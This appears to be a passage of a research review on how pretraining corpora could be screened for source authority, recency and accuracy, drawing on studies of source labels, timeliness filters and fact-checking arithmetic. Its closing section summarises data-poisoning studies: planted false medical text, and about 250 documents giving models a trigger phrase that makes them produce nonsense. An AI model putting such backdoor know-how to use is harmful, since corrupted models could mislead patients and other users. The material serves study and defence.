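Some developers have counted actual votes. OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. This was a simple way to find pages that someone had thought worth sharing. But people vote for links that are funny or that they agree with, and most voters on a medical story are not doctors. Votes and links both measure popularity, which may accompany expertise but is easy to gain without it.

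### Professional ratings

Several organisations employ people to assess news sites. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes how the two best-known ones work. NewsGuard, a company, scores sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether they publish false content, correct their errors and separate news from opinion. Researchers usually treat a score below 60 as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale where higher is worse, and labels sites at 7 or above "low" or "very low".

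These criteria are close to the questions a librarian asks about a publisher. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and concluded that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites. They then combined the six sets into a single score for each of 11,520 domains using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the one scale that best accounts for the variation in the ratings.

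Agreement among raters shows that they apply similar standards, which may not suit a particular reader. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a paper on how models that handle images judge news outlets, calls Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings "contested and Anglophone-centric" and treats them as one professional standard. Combining ratings also requires deciding which raters to trust. For its *Consensus Credibility Scores*, Science Feedback merges lists of 13 to 11,519 domains. It admits a list only if, among other criteria, reputable sources use it and its makers have committed to being non-partisan.

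Coverage is a more practical problem. In *News Reliability Ratings*, NewsGuard counts more than 35,000 rated sources, which it says account for over 95% of people's online engagement with news. That may be enough for a news reader, but a monthly crawl contains more than 40 million domains, and Lin and colleagues' list would cover about one in 4,000. Most of the others are not news sites, so criteria about separating news from opinion would be of little use for judging a plumbing manual or a chemistry course.

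Open lists tend to be smaller still, and they concentrate on bad sources. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) scored 2,672 domains using two existing lists, along with each domain's age, its popularity, how often fact-checkers had dealt with it, and Google's security warnings. Every domain is classed as fake, unreliable, mixed, conspiracy or satire, so a developer could use the set as a blocklist but not to identify good sources.

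Wikipedia's list of perennial sources comes closer to Wilson's idea than any of these. It summarises editors' past arguments about recurring sources and grades each source on a scale from generally reliable to deprecated. Editors can grade a publication differently by subject, and have judged *Rolling Stone* generally reliable on culture but generally unreliable on recent politics and society. They also judge sources for a stated purpose, which is citation in an encyclopedia article. But the list has only a few hundred entries, and it omits any source that nobody has argued about, however good that source is.

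### Ratings by language models

A language model can rate any site, which would solve the coverage problem if the ratings were good. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared ratings by three models, from Google, OpenAI and Meta, with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They note that researchers know little about how models arrive at such judgements, which makes it hard to tell when to rely on the judgements. If the rating model had a political lean, developers who filtered by its ratings would pass that lean into the corpus and then into models trained on it.

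The largest test so far uses Common Crawl itself. In *CrediBench* (2025), Kondrup, Yang and colleagues describe monthly maps of 45 to 51 million domains, each with at least a billion links and a sample of the sites' text. They trained models to predict the combined expert score from Lin and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1, and tested them on domains left out of the training. These are the average errors for December 2024:

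| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the average score) | 0.167 |
| Domain name, rated by GPT-5-mini | 0.162 |
| Domain name, rated by GPT-5-mini with web search | 0.158 |
| Links only | 0.128 |
| Text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text from several months | 0.107 |

GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, was barely more accurate than guessing the same rating for every domain. This comparison may slightly understate its ability, since a model that ranked every domain correctly but gave higher numbers than the experts would still have a large error. It also gave no rating for about 20% of the domains, usually because it had too little information about them, though web search reduced this to about 5%.

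The trained models did better, and the result is useful because they need only information already in the crawl. Their best average error is still about two thirds of the error from guessing the same score for every site, and for at least one site the prediction was off by half the scale. The experts rated only news domains, so the results don't show whether the method can recognise a good chemistry site.

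Kondrup and colleagues also assembled a much larger set of 662,575 domains labeled reliable or unreliable. Nearly all come from lists used to detect phishing or malware, so "reliable" mostly means free of phishing and malware. A model trained on the whole set classified 77.4% of the test domains correctly. One trained only on the misinformation labels got 47.1%, which is worse than chance. The signs of a careless newspaper seem to have little to do with the signs of a fake bank website, and a single credibility score mixes the two.

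A rating also needs a date. CNET, a technology news site, kept its domain when it changed hands in October 2020, but Wikipedia's editors rate its earlier articles as generally reliable and later ones less favourably. Anyone who buys a domain also gets its old links, and probably its good name for a while. Only 49% of the domains in *CrediBench*'s maps for October to December 2024 appear in all three months, partly because the crawler visits different sites each time. Dolma 3 drew on 104 crawls, so a single present-day rating for each domain would apply to pages published years apart, perhaps by different owners.

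### Labelling the source instead of excluding it

Developers who exclude unreliable sources must rate every site and choose a cut-off, and they would make many mistakes with signals this weak. They could instead keep the text and put the name of its source in front of it. This requires no rating, because the crawl already records the address of every page. The model can then learn how text from one site differs from text from another.

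Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) provided the best-known support for the idea in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on biographies of invented people, which included facts such as birth date, university and employer. They had generated every fact at random, so they could calculate how many bits of information the facts contained and how many a model had stored. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.

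They then mixed the useful biographies with junk, so that seven eighths of the tokens described 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared no more than once in the training data. With each useful fact still appearing 100 times, the model stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it had without the junk. Repeating each useful fact 300 times, which tripled the amount of training, raised this to a third. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, the model stored half as much as it had without junk, and with 300 repetitions it stored just as much. The researchers did not tell the model what the token meant, and they compared it to adding "wikipedia.org" to the start of every Wikipedia paragraph.

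This result is about memory, and "junk" has an unusual meaning here. The junk biographies were as well written and accurate as the useful ones, and were junk only because their facts hardly ever recurred. A model might treat a specialist archive full of facts found nowhere else in much the same way, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a model would favour reliable sources over merely repetitive ones.

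Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried source labels on real web pages. Their method, MeCo, works as follows:

1. For the first 90% of training, the domain name comes before each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. The model sees the label but trains only on predicting the document.
3. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, the documents have no labels, so that the model learns to work without them.

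The models had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on text from DCLM's corpus. After 160 billion tokens, the model trained on labelled text averaged 56.7 on ten tests, against 55.7 for the model trained ordinarily. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The final cooldown on unlabelled text is essential, because a model trained only on labelled text scored 50.3 when tested without labels.

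The labels also let users steer the finished model. When the researchers put the address of a children's trivia site before common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, a message board notorious for offensive posts. During training, however, the reputation of the names did not measurably affect the results. When the researchers replaced every domain name with a random string, so that all Wikipedia pages began with the same meaningless code, the model again averaged 56.7. The labels only had to show which documents belonged together.

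#### Which labels help

In later experiments, the benefit depended on how the model was used. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated text from artificial grammars, with labels showing which rules had produced each sample. They then had the models complete samples from their opening symbols, without a label. Given five symbols, the model trained without labels produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, and the model trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, the two performed about equally, and models trained with partial labels did slightly better.

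An equation in *Steerable by Design* (2026) helps to explain this. If *f* is the source of a text, a model that does not see the label in effect computes

p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

with the sum taken over all possible sources. It has to guess where the text comes from and then predict how that source would continue. A model trained with labels gets plenty of practice at prediction but less at guessing the source, and a short prompt gives it little to guess from.

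Real web text shows a milder version of the same effect. For *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. When each test question came with five worked examples, a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses as labels matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels. With no examples, the gain almost vanished. They could not reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because they used different data and test software.

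A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), compared more kinds of label in the same setting. The ordinary model averaged 46.7 after training on 100 billion tokens.

| Label before each document | Average score | Tokens needed to match the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 60 billion |
| FineWeb-Edu quality score, three levels | 46.6 | No saving |
| The same score in steps of a tenth | 47.3 | 60 billion |
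| Topic and format from a fixed list of 576 combinations | 46.7 | No saving |
| Topic and format in a model's own words | 47.3 | 80 billion |

Only detailed labels helped. Giving the model both the address and the detailed quality score brought no lasting improvement over giving it either alone. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to label sources by authority, because professional ratings usually consist of a few broad grades. The address alone might well help the model more than a grade that took an expert a day to work out.

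Labels can also help a model give the right answer for a particular reader. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, point out that a model asked when the school year starts will say September, which is wrong in Australia. They trained models on news articles labelled with web address, country and continent, and compared them with models trained on the same articles without labels. At test time they gave the labelled models the reader's country and gave the others no location. On questions whose answer depends on the country, the labelled models were more accurate by 6.7 percentage points at one billion parameters and 9.2 at three billion. Some of that gain may come from being told the country at test time, because the benefit of training with labels was modest when both kinds of model had that information. On pairs of questions with different right answers in two countries,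 the larger labelled model shifted towards the right answer for both in 24.1% of cases, against 21.4% for the unlabelled one. A blocklist can't record that an Australian education department has authority on Australian school terms but not on American ones.

At least one released model has already been trained with such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting each document's type, language, domain and source before its text during pretraining.

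#### Whether a label makes a model more truthful

None of these experiments tested whether a model believes reliable sources more. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this on a small scale in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, by further training a pretrained model. They replaced the names of famous people with random codes and added statements that linked codes to names. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always fitted the other facts in the training data, and statements with the second never did.

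The researchers then trained the model on new statements with both tags, all of them correct this time, and asked questions about the people. The model used the statements under the first tag more than those under the second. The effect was small, first became noticeable at about one billion parameters, and was stronger in larger models. In one test, a tag the model had never seen did better than the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

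"Reliable" here means consistent with the rest of the training data, so a source that repeats a popular error would count as reliable, while one that corrects it might not.

Labels also introduce a weakness, since anyone can write one. Gao and colleagues improved some answers by using the address of a nonexistent quiz site. *Steerable by Design* points out that even without a false address, a few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift a model's guess about the source. Its developers therefore send the label through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. *Brand-as-Memory* describes a similar danger with news images, where someone could use a trusted outlet's name to make false content seem credible.

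Excluding a false page keeps the model from learning its content. Labelling leaves the page in the corpus, so the model still learns the content, and most users will ask their questions without naming a source. Excluding phishing pages and sites that nearly every rater puts at the bottom loses little useful material. For the many sites in between, most of which no expert has rated, labelling seems the better choice, because a mistaken rating does not remove anything from the corpus.

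No published study appears to have filtered a pretraining corpus by the rated authority of its sources and then measured whether the model became more truthful. The nearest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The ordinary model scored 35.2, one trained with source labels scored 38.5, and one trained on text selected by DCLM's quality classifier scored 37.8. But training the ordinary model on 80 billion more tokens also raised its score to 37.8. With one training run for each method and at most 1,000 questions, differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

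The missing experiment would need only modest computing power by the standards of the field. Gao and colleagues put the pretraining time for one of their 1.6-billion-parameter models at roughly 1,500 hours on a single graphics processor. A team could train one model on sites that Lin and colleagues' experts rated highly, a second on a random selection of rated sites with the same number of tokens, and a third on that random selection with source labels. The team would also need to match the subjects of the two selections, since the comparison could otherwise measure differences in topic.

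## Should a training corpus prefer recent text?

Currency looks like the easiest of the librarians' criteria to automate, because it seems to need only a date and an age limit. The CREW manual gives age limits, so a corpus builder could in principle copy them and drop every page that exceeds them.

### What the age limits assume

Larson calls the limits rules of thumb, based on professional opinion and practical experience, and most of them come with exceptions.

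| Subject | Age limit | Exceptions and advice |
|---|---|---|
| Almanacs and statistics | 2 years | Keep one or two earlier editions |
| Computers | 3 years | 1 to 2 years for hardware and software, up to 10 for programming languages still in use |
| Medicine | 5 years | 3 years at most for drug guides, while anatomy changes more slowly |
| Political science | 5 years | Books of local political history can stay indefinitely |
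| Mathematics | 10 years | Judge mainly by faults and lack of use |
| Philosophy | 15 years | Most of it does not go out of date |
| Car repair manuals | None | Judge by use and condition |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that knowledge in a subject goes out of date at a fairly steady rate and that a newer book is available to buy. They also suit a reader who may borrow only one book and trust it. A language model trains on the 2004 page that lists nine planets along with many later pages that list eight, so one old page may do little harm. But if old pages outnumber new ones, the model may learn the old count better.

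### How the age of text affects a model

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large set of measurements. The researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on corpora that differed in age, filtering or sources. To test the effect of age, they trained four of the models on versions of C4, a filtered web corpus, with pages crawled up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on examples of a particular task) and tested it on examples from different years. The five tasks used news, Twitter posts and scientific papers.

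Scores fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year separating the pretraining data from the test data. The drop was largest on the two news tasks, at 0.59 and 0.73 points a year. Fine-tuning on examples from the same year as the test data did not prevent this drop, although a mismatch in the fine-tuning examples lowered scores much more, by 2.84 points a year. The pretraining effect almost disappeared in models with 20 million parameters, so larger models may be more sensitive to it.

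Models did worse when their training text was either older or newer than the test. Those trained on text up to 2022 did worse than older models on tests from the Obama years, although the loss was steeper when the test was newer than the training text. The best corpus was therefore the one closest in time to the questions, which favours recent text only to the extent that people ask about the present.

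Other models in the set were trained on filtered text. Removing the 9% of C4 that a quality classifier scored lowest raised average performance on question answering by 2.5%, even though it left less text. A stricter filter that kept 46% of the text raised it by only 0.7%, and every level of filtering hurt performance on questions about books. Filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce it, but also worse at recognising it and at answering unrelated questions. The strictest toxicity filter lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%. Removing whole sources lowered performance more. Without Common Crawl, the average fell by 4.8%.

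The researchers also found that later crawls scored lower for quality, so a quality filter could unintentionally tilt a corpus towards older text.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the effect of age on prediction itself. They trained separate models of 411 million parameters on single years of FineWeb-Edu, DCLM's corpus and Nemotron-CC, and tested each model on every year. If L(s, t) is the loss, or prediction error, of a model trained on year *s* and tested on year *t*, the cost of the mismatch is

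ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting the second term adjusts for some years being harder to predict than others. In all three corpora, performance fell smoothly as the gap between the years grew, and again it fell more when the training text was older than the test text. Some of this comes from changes in the crawl, since Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017 and the number of hosts in these corpora doubled or tripled.

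#### Which subjects benefit from old text

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of CREW's subject-by-subject limits in *TiC-LM*. They divided Common Crawl into 114 monthly sets, from May 2013 to July 2024, trained models of 3 billion parameters on the first month, then updated them one month at a time. Some models trained only on the new month at each step, while others also repeated text from earlier months. The table gives their error on material from about the same date as their latest training text. Zero means the model did as well as one trained from scratch on all the months together, and lower is better.

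| Test material | New month only | Half new, half older | Equal shares of all months so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Programming questions and answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Old text helped with mathematics and hurt with programming, as Larson's limits of ten years for mathematics and three for computing would suggest. But a single age limit for computing would suit only one of NumPy and PyTorch, even though both are software libraries for numerical work and books about them would probably share a shelf. NumPy dates from 1995, so old crawls contain plenty about it. PyTorch came out in 2016, and the researchers think that repeating old crawls hurt because it used up training on pages from before PyTorch existed. Old text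 can thus do harm by taking up space in the corpus, even when it is accurate.

Developers can also keep an old corpus and train the finished model further on recent text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using FineWeb-Edu pages newer than each model's original training data. Five of the six improved on questions about news from the later period. Average performance on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original. Training on 6 billion tokens with high educational scores worked as well as training on a broader selection of 40 billion.

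The averages don't show the questions on which models got worse. On true-or-false questions about later events, the most improved model got 25.3% of the questions right that it had previously got wrong, and 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right. Five of the models also improved on questions about earlier events, probably because the later crawls contained so many older pages.

### The Amazon timeliness study

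*Unlocking Latent Value*, a June 2026 Amazon study by Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, added a timeliness label to the twelve labels of *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*. The label rates how long the information on a page stays useful. It has five levels, and a sixth for pages that cannot be classified.

| Level | Name | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly time-sensitive | Breaking news and stock prices, outdated within hours or days |
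| 2 | Predominantly time-sensitive | Quarterly reports and product launches, outdated within weeks or months |
| 3 | Balanced | Particular events, with some lasting principles |
| 4 | Predominantly evergreen | General knowledge with a few dated details |
| 5 | Completely evergreen | Scientific laws, mathematics, historical facts and how-to guides |
| 6 | Indeterminate | Too little context to judge |

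Qwen2.5-32B labelled 14 million web pages on this scale, and the team trained smaller models to reproduce its labels. The team then used a private Amazon corpus, which three combined quality classifiers had sorted into 200 groups. Developers would normally train mainly on the best group, number 200. The team instead took groups 191 to 199 and kept only the completely evergreen pages, about a third of the text.

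Models trained on these pages did better on mathematical reasoning and coding than models trained on everything in group 200. Applying the evergreen filter to group 200 also improved results. Predominantly time-sensitive pages hurt performance most on Minerva-Math, a test of harder mathematics. A blend with 75% evergreen and 10% time-sensitive text reduced the error on that test by 7.8%, compared with 11.8% for evergreen text alone.

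The best filter required a page to be completely evergreen, to show at least intermediate reasoning, and to need more than a general reader's education. It kept 10.3% of the text in groups 191 to 199. The filtered text produced 10.9% less error than group 200 on Minerva-Math and 13.7% less on two coding tests, but did slightly worse on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. Even pages from groups 150 to 190, which developers often discard entirely, beat group 200 on coding after the same filtering.

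#### Durability and newness

These results reverse the usual view of currency, in which a work is current if it contains the latest knowledge. This morning's news is as current as possible by that definition, but it ranks at the bottom of the Amazon scale. A tutorial on long division belongs at the top whether it was written in 2009 or last week. Librarians use CREW to identify books that have outlived their shelf life, while the Amazon filter selects pages that will stay useful for a long time.

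The kind of writing is a likelier explanation for these results than its shelf life. News articles make up 85.4% of the most time-sensitive text, while the evergreen text is mostly explanatory articles, tutorials, question-and-answer forums, academic writing and software documentation. About 32% of the evergreen text contains intermediate or advanced reasoning, compared with about 6% of the most time-sensitive text. Shelf life can't explain the results, because mathematics and coding problems barely go out of date. A long shelf life should still suit a language model, since nobody can weed outdated text from it after training.

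The team checked that the label adds something beyond the labels for education and reasoning, but it did not compare evergreen and time-sensitive pages of the same type. Much of the benefit may come from selecting certain genres, as Wettig and colleagues found with FineWeb-Edu's filter.

The tests also could not measure what the filter loses, because they cover school word problems, harder mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but not current facts. A model that had never trained on a news story would lose few points on them. The models also trained on at most 56.6 billion tokens, almost all the evidence comes from English text, and nobody outside Amazon can inspect the corpus.

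The label does not detect outdated information either. A clear introduction to the nine planets would probably count as completely evergreen, because the scale puts scientific facts at level 5 and has no level for facts that have since changed. The scale also treats how-to guides as durable, whereas Larson would discard many computer guides after three years.

The second new label, cultural specificity, runs from highly localised text, such as restaurant reviews and local government notices, to universal text, such as mathematics. Keeping only universal pages improved reasoning and coding but slightly lowered scores on MMLU, which includes law and social science. The team suggests that developers working in other languages might use the label to find local knowledge that English pages lack.

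### The trouble with dates

Any rule about age needs a date for each page. The crawl always records the date when the software collected a page, but the page may be far older. In the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used, only 30 to 40% of the addresses were new, and the pages at the other addresses might not have changed since the previous visit. A page's own date, if it has one, can disappear during text extraction.

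These problems affect the information in a finished model. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) compared these dates with each model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, the date of the version that the model predicted best. It tested the models on monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 heavily edited articles.

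The RedPajama models' training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models best matched Wikipedia as it was in 2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the data were versions from before 2023, often picked up by web crawls. Deduplication missed them because small edits or copying to another site made them look different. The Pile, another training corpus, included the same March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it matched that month closely. Without the extra copies, the best match moved to an earlier date.

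van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tried another method. They gave models openings such as "In 2022 there" and checked whether the likeliest next word was in the past tense or in the present or future. The first year for which "is" or "will" beat "was" indicates the year that the model treats as the present.

| Model | End of training data | Wikipedia version it predicts best | Year implied by verb tense |
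|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | Early 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Across 13 models, the tense method's estimate of when the training data ended was off by 0.85 years on average, and the Wikipedia method's by 2.71 years. The two methods measure different things, though. A model trained on some text from late 2023 can still match the 2019 version of an encyclopedia best. For someone asking about tax rules, the date of that version may matter more than the date the training data ended.

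Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't reliably establish the date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the developer's cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4 as January 2025, but the model gave April 2024 when asked, and tests of its knowledge pointed to two dates, February 2023 and December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past the published cutoff.

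### Drop it, label it or look it up

The simplest rule would be to drop old text, but the crawl date is a poor tool for this because it doesn't show how old a page is. It is more useful for keeping new text out, since a page can't be newer than its crawl. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters whose training data ends in successive years from 2013 to 2024. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a similar family. Both families were for tasks such as forecasting share prices, where a model trained on the outcome has an unfair advantage. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) applies the same idea to a corpus of scanned texts from before 1913.

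Models like these need the old text that an age limit would discard, and so do historians. Zichert and Simons (2026) warn in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* that models trained without historical questions in mind may project present-day meanings onto older texts. Text from before 2022 is also largely free of machine writing. Dropping old text would also make models worse at mathematics, so a general age limit seems a bad idea.

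A narrower rule would drop only superseded versions of the same page, much as Dolma 3's builders kept the latest copy from each cluster of near-duplicates. Even this has risks, because the FineWeb team found that removing duplicates across all its crawls left worse text behind, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Developers could instead repeat the newest copy of a reference work, as the Pile's builders did, so that it outweighs the old ones.

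Labelling keeps old text and puts a date in front of it. Dhingra et al. and Rosin et al. tried this on a smaller scale in 2022, and Li, Armandpour et al. suggest it as a next step for models trained on web crawls. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) reviews other early methods, which trained models to predict a document's date or fill in missing time expressions.

*TiMoE* (2025) provides some evidence for a related approach. Its developers trained separate parts of a model on text from different periods, and switched off any part with training data newer than the date of the question. This produced roughly 15% fewer answers that did not fit the date, but the model did slightly worse than an ordinary one on eight standard tests. The text was dated by when it was collected, so some of it was probably assigned to the wrong period. As with source labels, a wrong date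 label does less harm than a wrong deletion. Developers could label each page with the date it was collected and the date it was written, and leave the second blank if it is unknown.

The third option is to have the model search for current information when someone uses it. Libraries already do something similar. Larson notes that the most current encyclopedia is probably the one online, and that government agencies post the latest laws on the internet. For prices, office-holders and yesterday's news, a search will be more current than any training corpus, since pretraining ends months before most people use the model.

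Search works less well when nothing prompts the model to use it. Developers often put today's date in the model's instructions, but van Adrichem and colleagues found that this changes only part of its behaviour. When the instructions gave a new year, models named it as the current year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tenses changed to match in only 1.7% of cases. A model could therefore give the right date and still treat an old fact as current, although the researchers did not test how often that leads to wrong answers.

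On this evidence, developers should keep most old text, label it with whatever dates they have, and rely on search for facts that change within months. Old medical advice is the strongest case for deletion, because someone may act on an answer without checking it. Larson's three-year limit for drug guides would be practical for a small set of medical publishers that date their pages properly, and it would remove very little text from the corpus.

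## Can a corpus be screened for accuracy?

Excluding old pages removes outdated drug guides, but a new page can also give the wrong dose. Librarians leave most fact-checking to a book's editors and reviewers. Most web pages have had neither, so corpus builders who want accurate text would have to check the pages directly.

### Accuracy ratings by language models

The cheapest method is to have a language model rate each page, and several developers now do this. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* lists eight measures for web pages, including factual accuracy, grammar and information density. The developers selected pages by combining the scores, so a page with factual errors may still be selected if its grammar is good.

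*Edu-QuRating* (2026) used a model with 4 billion parameters to score 322 million documents for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. It kept only the documents in the upper half on all three, so a high score for teaching could not make up for a low score for accuracy. This left 16% of the documents, close to the 12.5% that would have passed if the three scores were unrelated, so the accuracy score probably isn't just another measure of good teaching. But a cut at the midpoint removes half of the documents regardless of how many contain errors.

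It is hard to tell how often such ratings are right, because developers usually test them against other models' ratings. For the technical correctness label in *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, kappa was 0.52 for the model that supplied the labels and only 0.60 for DeepSeek-V3, which is about twenty times larger. Yet the small model trained on those labels scored higher than both, at 0.72. It may have smoothed out some of the inconsistencies in its training labels, which would make its own labels more consistent without adding any knowledge of the facts.

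The small model needed only about 14 milliseconds of processor time per page. Larger models store more facts but take more computation to run. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) calculates that using an 8-billion-parameter classifier to find factual documents in its whole corpus would take over 200,000 processor-hours. Putting lighter filters in front of the classifier cut the computation more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. The classifier looks for useful factual material, not errors, but an error-checking model of the same size would need a similar amount of computation.

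Filtering by such labels improves training modestly. Models that Varshney and colleagues trained only on pages labelled "highly correct" generally did better on reasoning, mathematics and coding than models trained on the unfiltered text. Five other labels, including timeliness and educational level, had stronger effects, and the team used those to build its combined filters.

### Checking claims one at a time

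A more direct method is to split each page into separate claims and look each one up in a trusted reference. If an average page makes 30 claims, a billion pages need 30 billion lookups. Even if the checker wrongly rejects only 1% of true claims, a page with 30 true claims has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of at least one false alarm. Builders could accept pages with a few rejected claims, but then a page with a single dangerous error would pass.

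The reference used for checking also has to contain the fact. A local historian's page about a village may be worth having because no encyclopedia covers the place, but that also leaves a checker with nothing to compare the page with.

Medicine is a better candidate, since large databases already record which drugs treat which diseases. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues proposed checking models' medical answers against such a database. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a trade press report on the study, their method could catch around 90% of harmful content. However, checking answers takes much less work than checking a corpus, and the result does not show how many accurate web pages the method would reject.

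Builders without a reference to check against could compare pages with one another and accept the majority answer. Suppose five pages give the length of a river, and each has an 80% chance of being right. If their errors are independent and all the wrong pages give the same length, the majority is right 94% of the time. If four of the pages copied the fifth, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Copying is very common on the web, and removing duplicates does not catch paraphrases.

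Most sources can also be out of date. Just after Pluto's reclassification, nearly every page about the planets still listed nine. A filter based on agreement would have discarded the first pages that correctly listed eight.

### The arithmetic of rare defects

When serious errors are rare, even a very good checker can flag more sound pages than false ones. Suppose a corpus has one billion pages, and one in a thousand is seriously false. A checker catches 95% of the false pages and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, which is probably better than current models could manage. It would still flag about 10 million sound pages along with 950,000 false ones.

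There are one million false pages, and the checker removes 950,000 of them. There are 999 million sound pages, and it removes 9.99 million of those. About 91% of what it discards was therefore fine. In general, if *q* is the share of false pages, *c* the share of them that the checker catches, and *f* the share of sound pages that it wrongly flags, then

sound share of discards = (1 − q)f / (qc + (1 − q)f)

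The result depends heavily on *q* and *f*, as the table shows for a checker that always catches 95% of false pages.

| False pages in the corpus | Sound pages wrongly flagged | False pages removed | Sound pages removed | Sound share of discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 950,000 | 9.99 million | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 950,000 | 999,000 | 51% |
| 1 in 20 | 1% | 47.5 million | 9.5 million | 17% |

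A librarian would not accept a weeding rule that was wrong nine times out of ten, and Larson would have someone look at each candidate for removal. At ten minutes a page, reviewing the 10.9 million flagged pages would take about 900 years of full-time work. It would be more practical to run a second automatic check on the flagged pages and discard those it also flags. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, 10% of the discarded pages would be sound, but the number of false pages left in the corpus would rise from 50,000 to 97,500. Two language models are likely to share many mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller than this.

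On the other hand, the first checker removes only about 1% of the corpus, whereas FineWeb-Edu's filter discards over 90%. Losing ten million pages would hardly matter to a developer with plenty of text if the losses were random, but a model is most likely to reject true statements that are unusual, such as a recent discovery or a fact that few other pages mention. Ordinary filters already lose useful material of this kind. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that, of the useful factual documents found among top search results, 59% were in the raw corpus but only 35% survived the final selection.

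The last row of the table suggests that a checker is more useful on subjects where false pages are common, such as miracle cures, because a far smaller share of its discards there are mistakes. Builders could run it only on those subjects.

### How much falsehood causes harm

After the first check in the example, false pages still make up about 0.005% of the corpus. Alber and colleagues found harm at an even lower share. They put false medical information into a popular training corpus and examined the resulting models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, the health system where some of the researchers work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

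The corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*. Developers who choose training text by test scores, as the Dolma 3 team did, might therefore never notice the corruption.

The two percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers aimed their false information at particular medical topics, while ordinary errors are scattered across every subject. If a topic takes up 0.01% of a corpus, false text equal to 0.001% of the corpus is a tenth of everything on that topic. That proportion probably matters more than the false text's share of the whole corpus.

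For deliberately planted text, even its share of the corpus may be a poor guide to the harm it does. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents intended to make a model produce nonsense whenever it met a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest models were no better protected than the smallest, even though they trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

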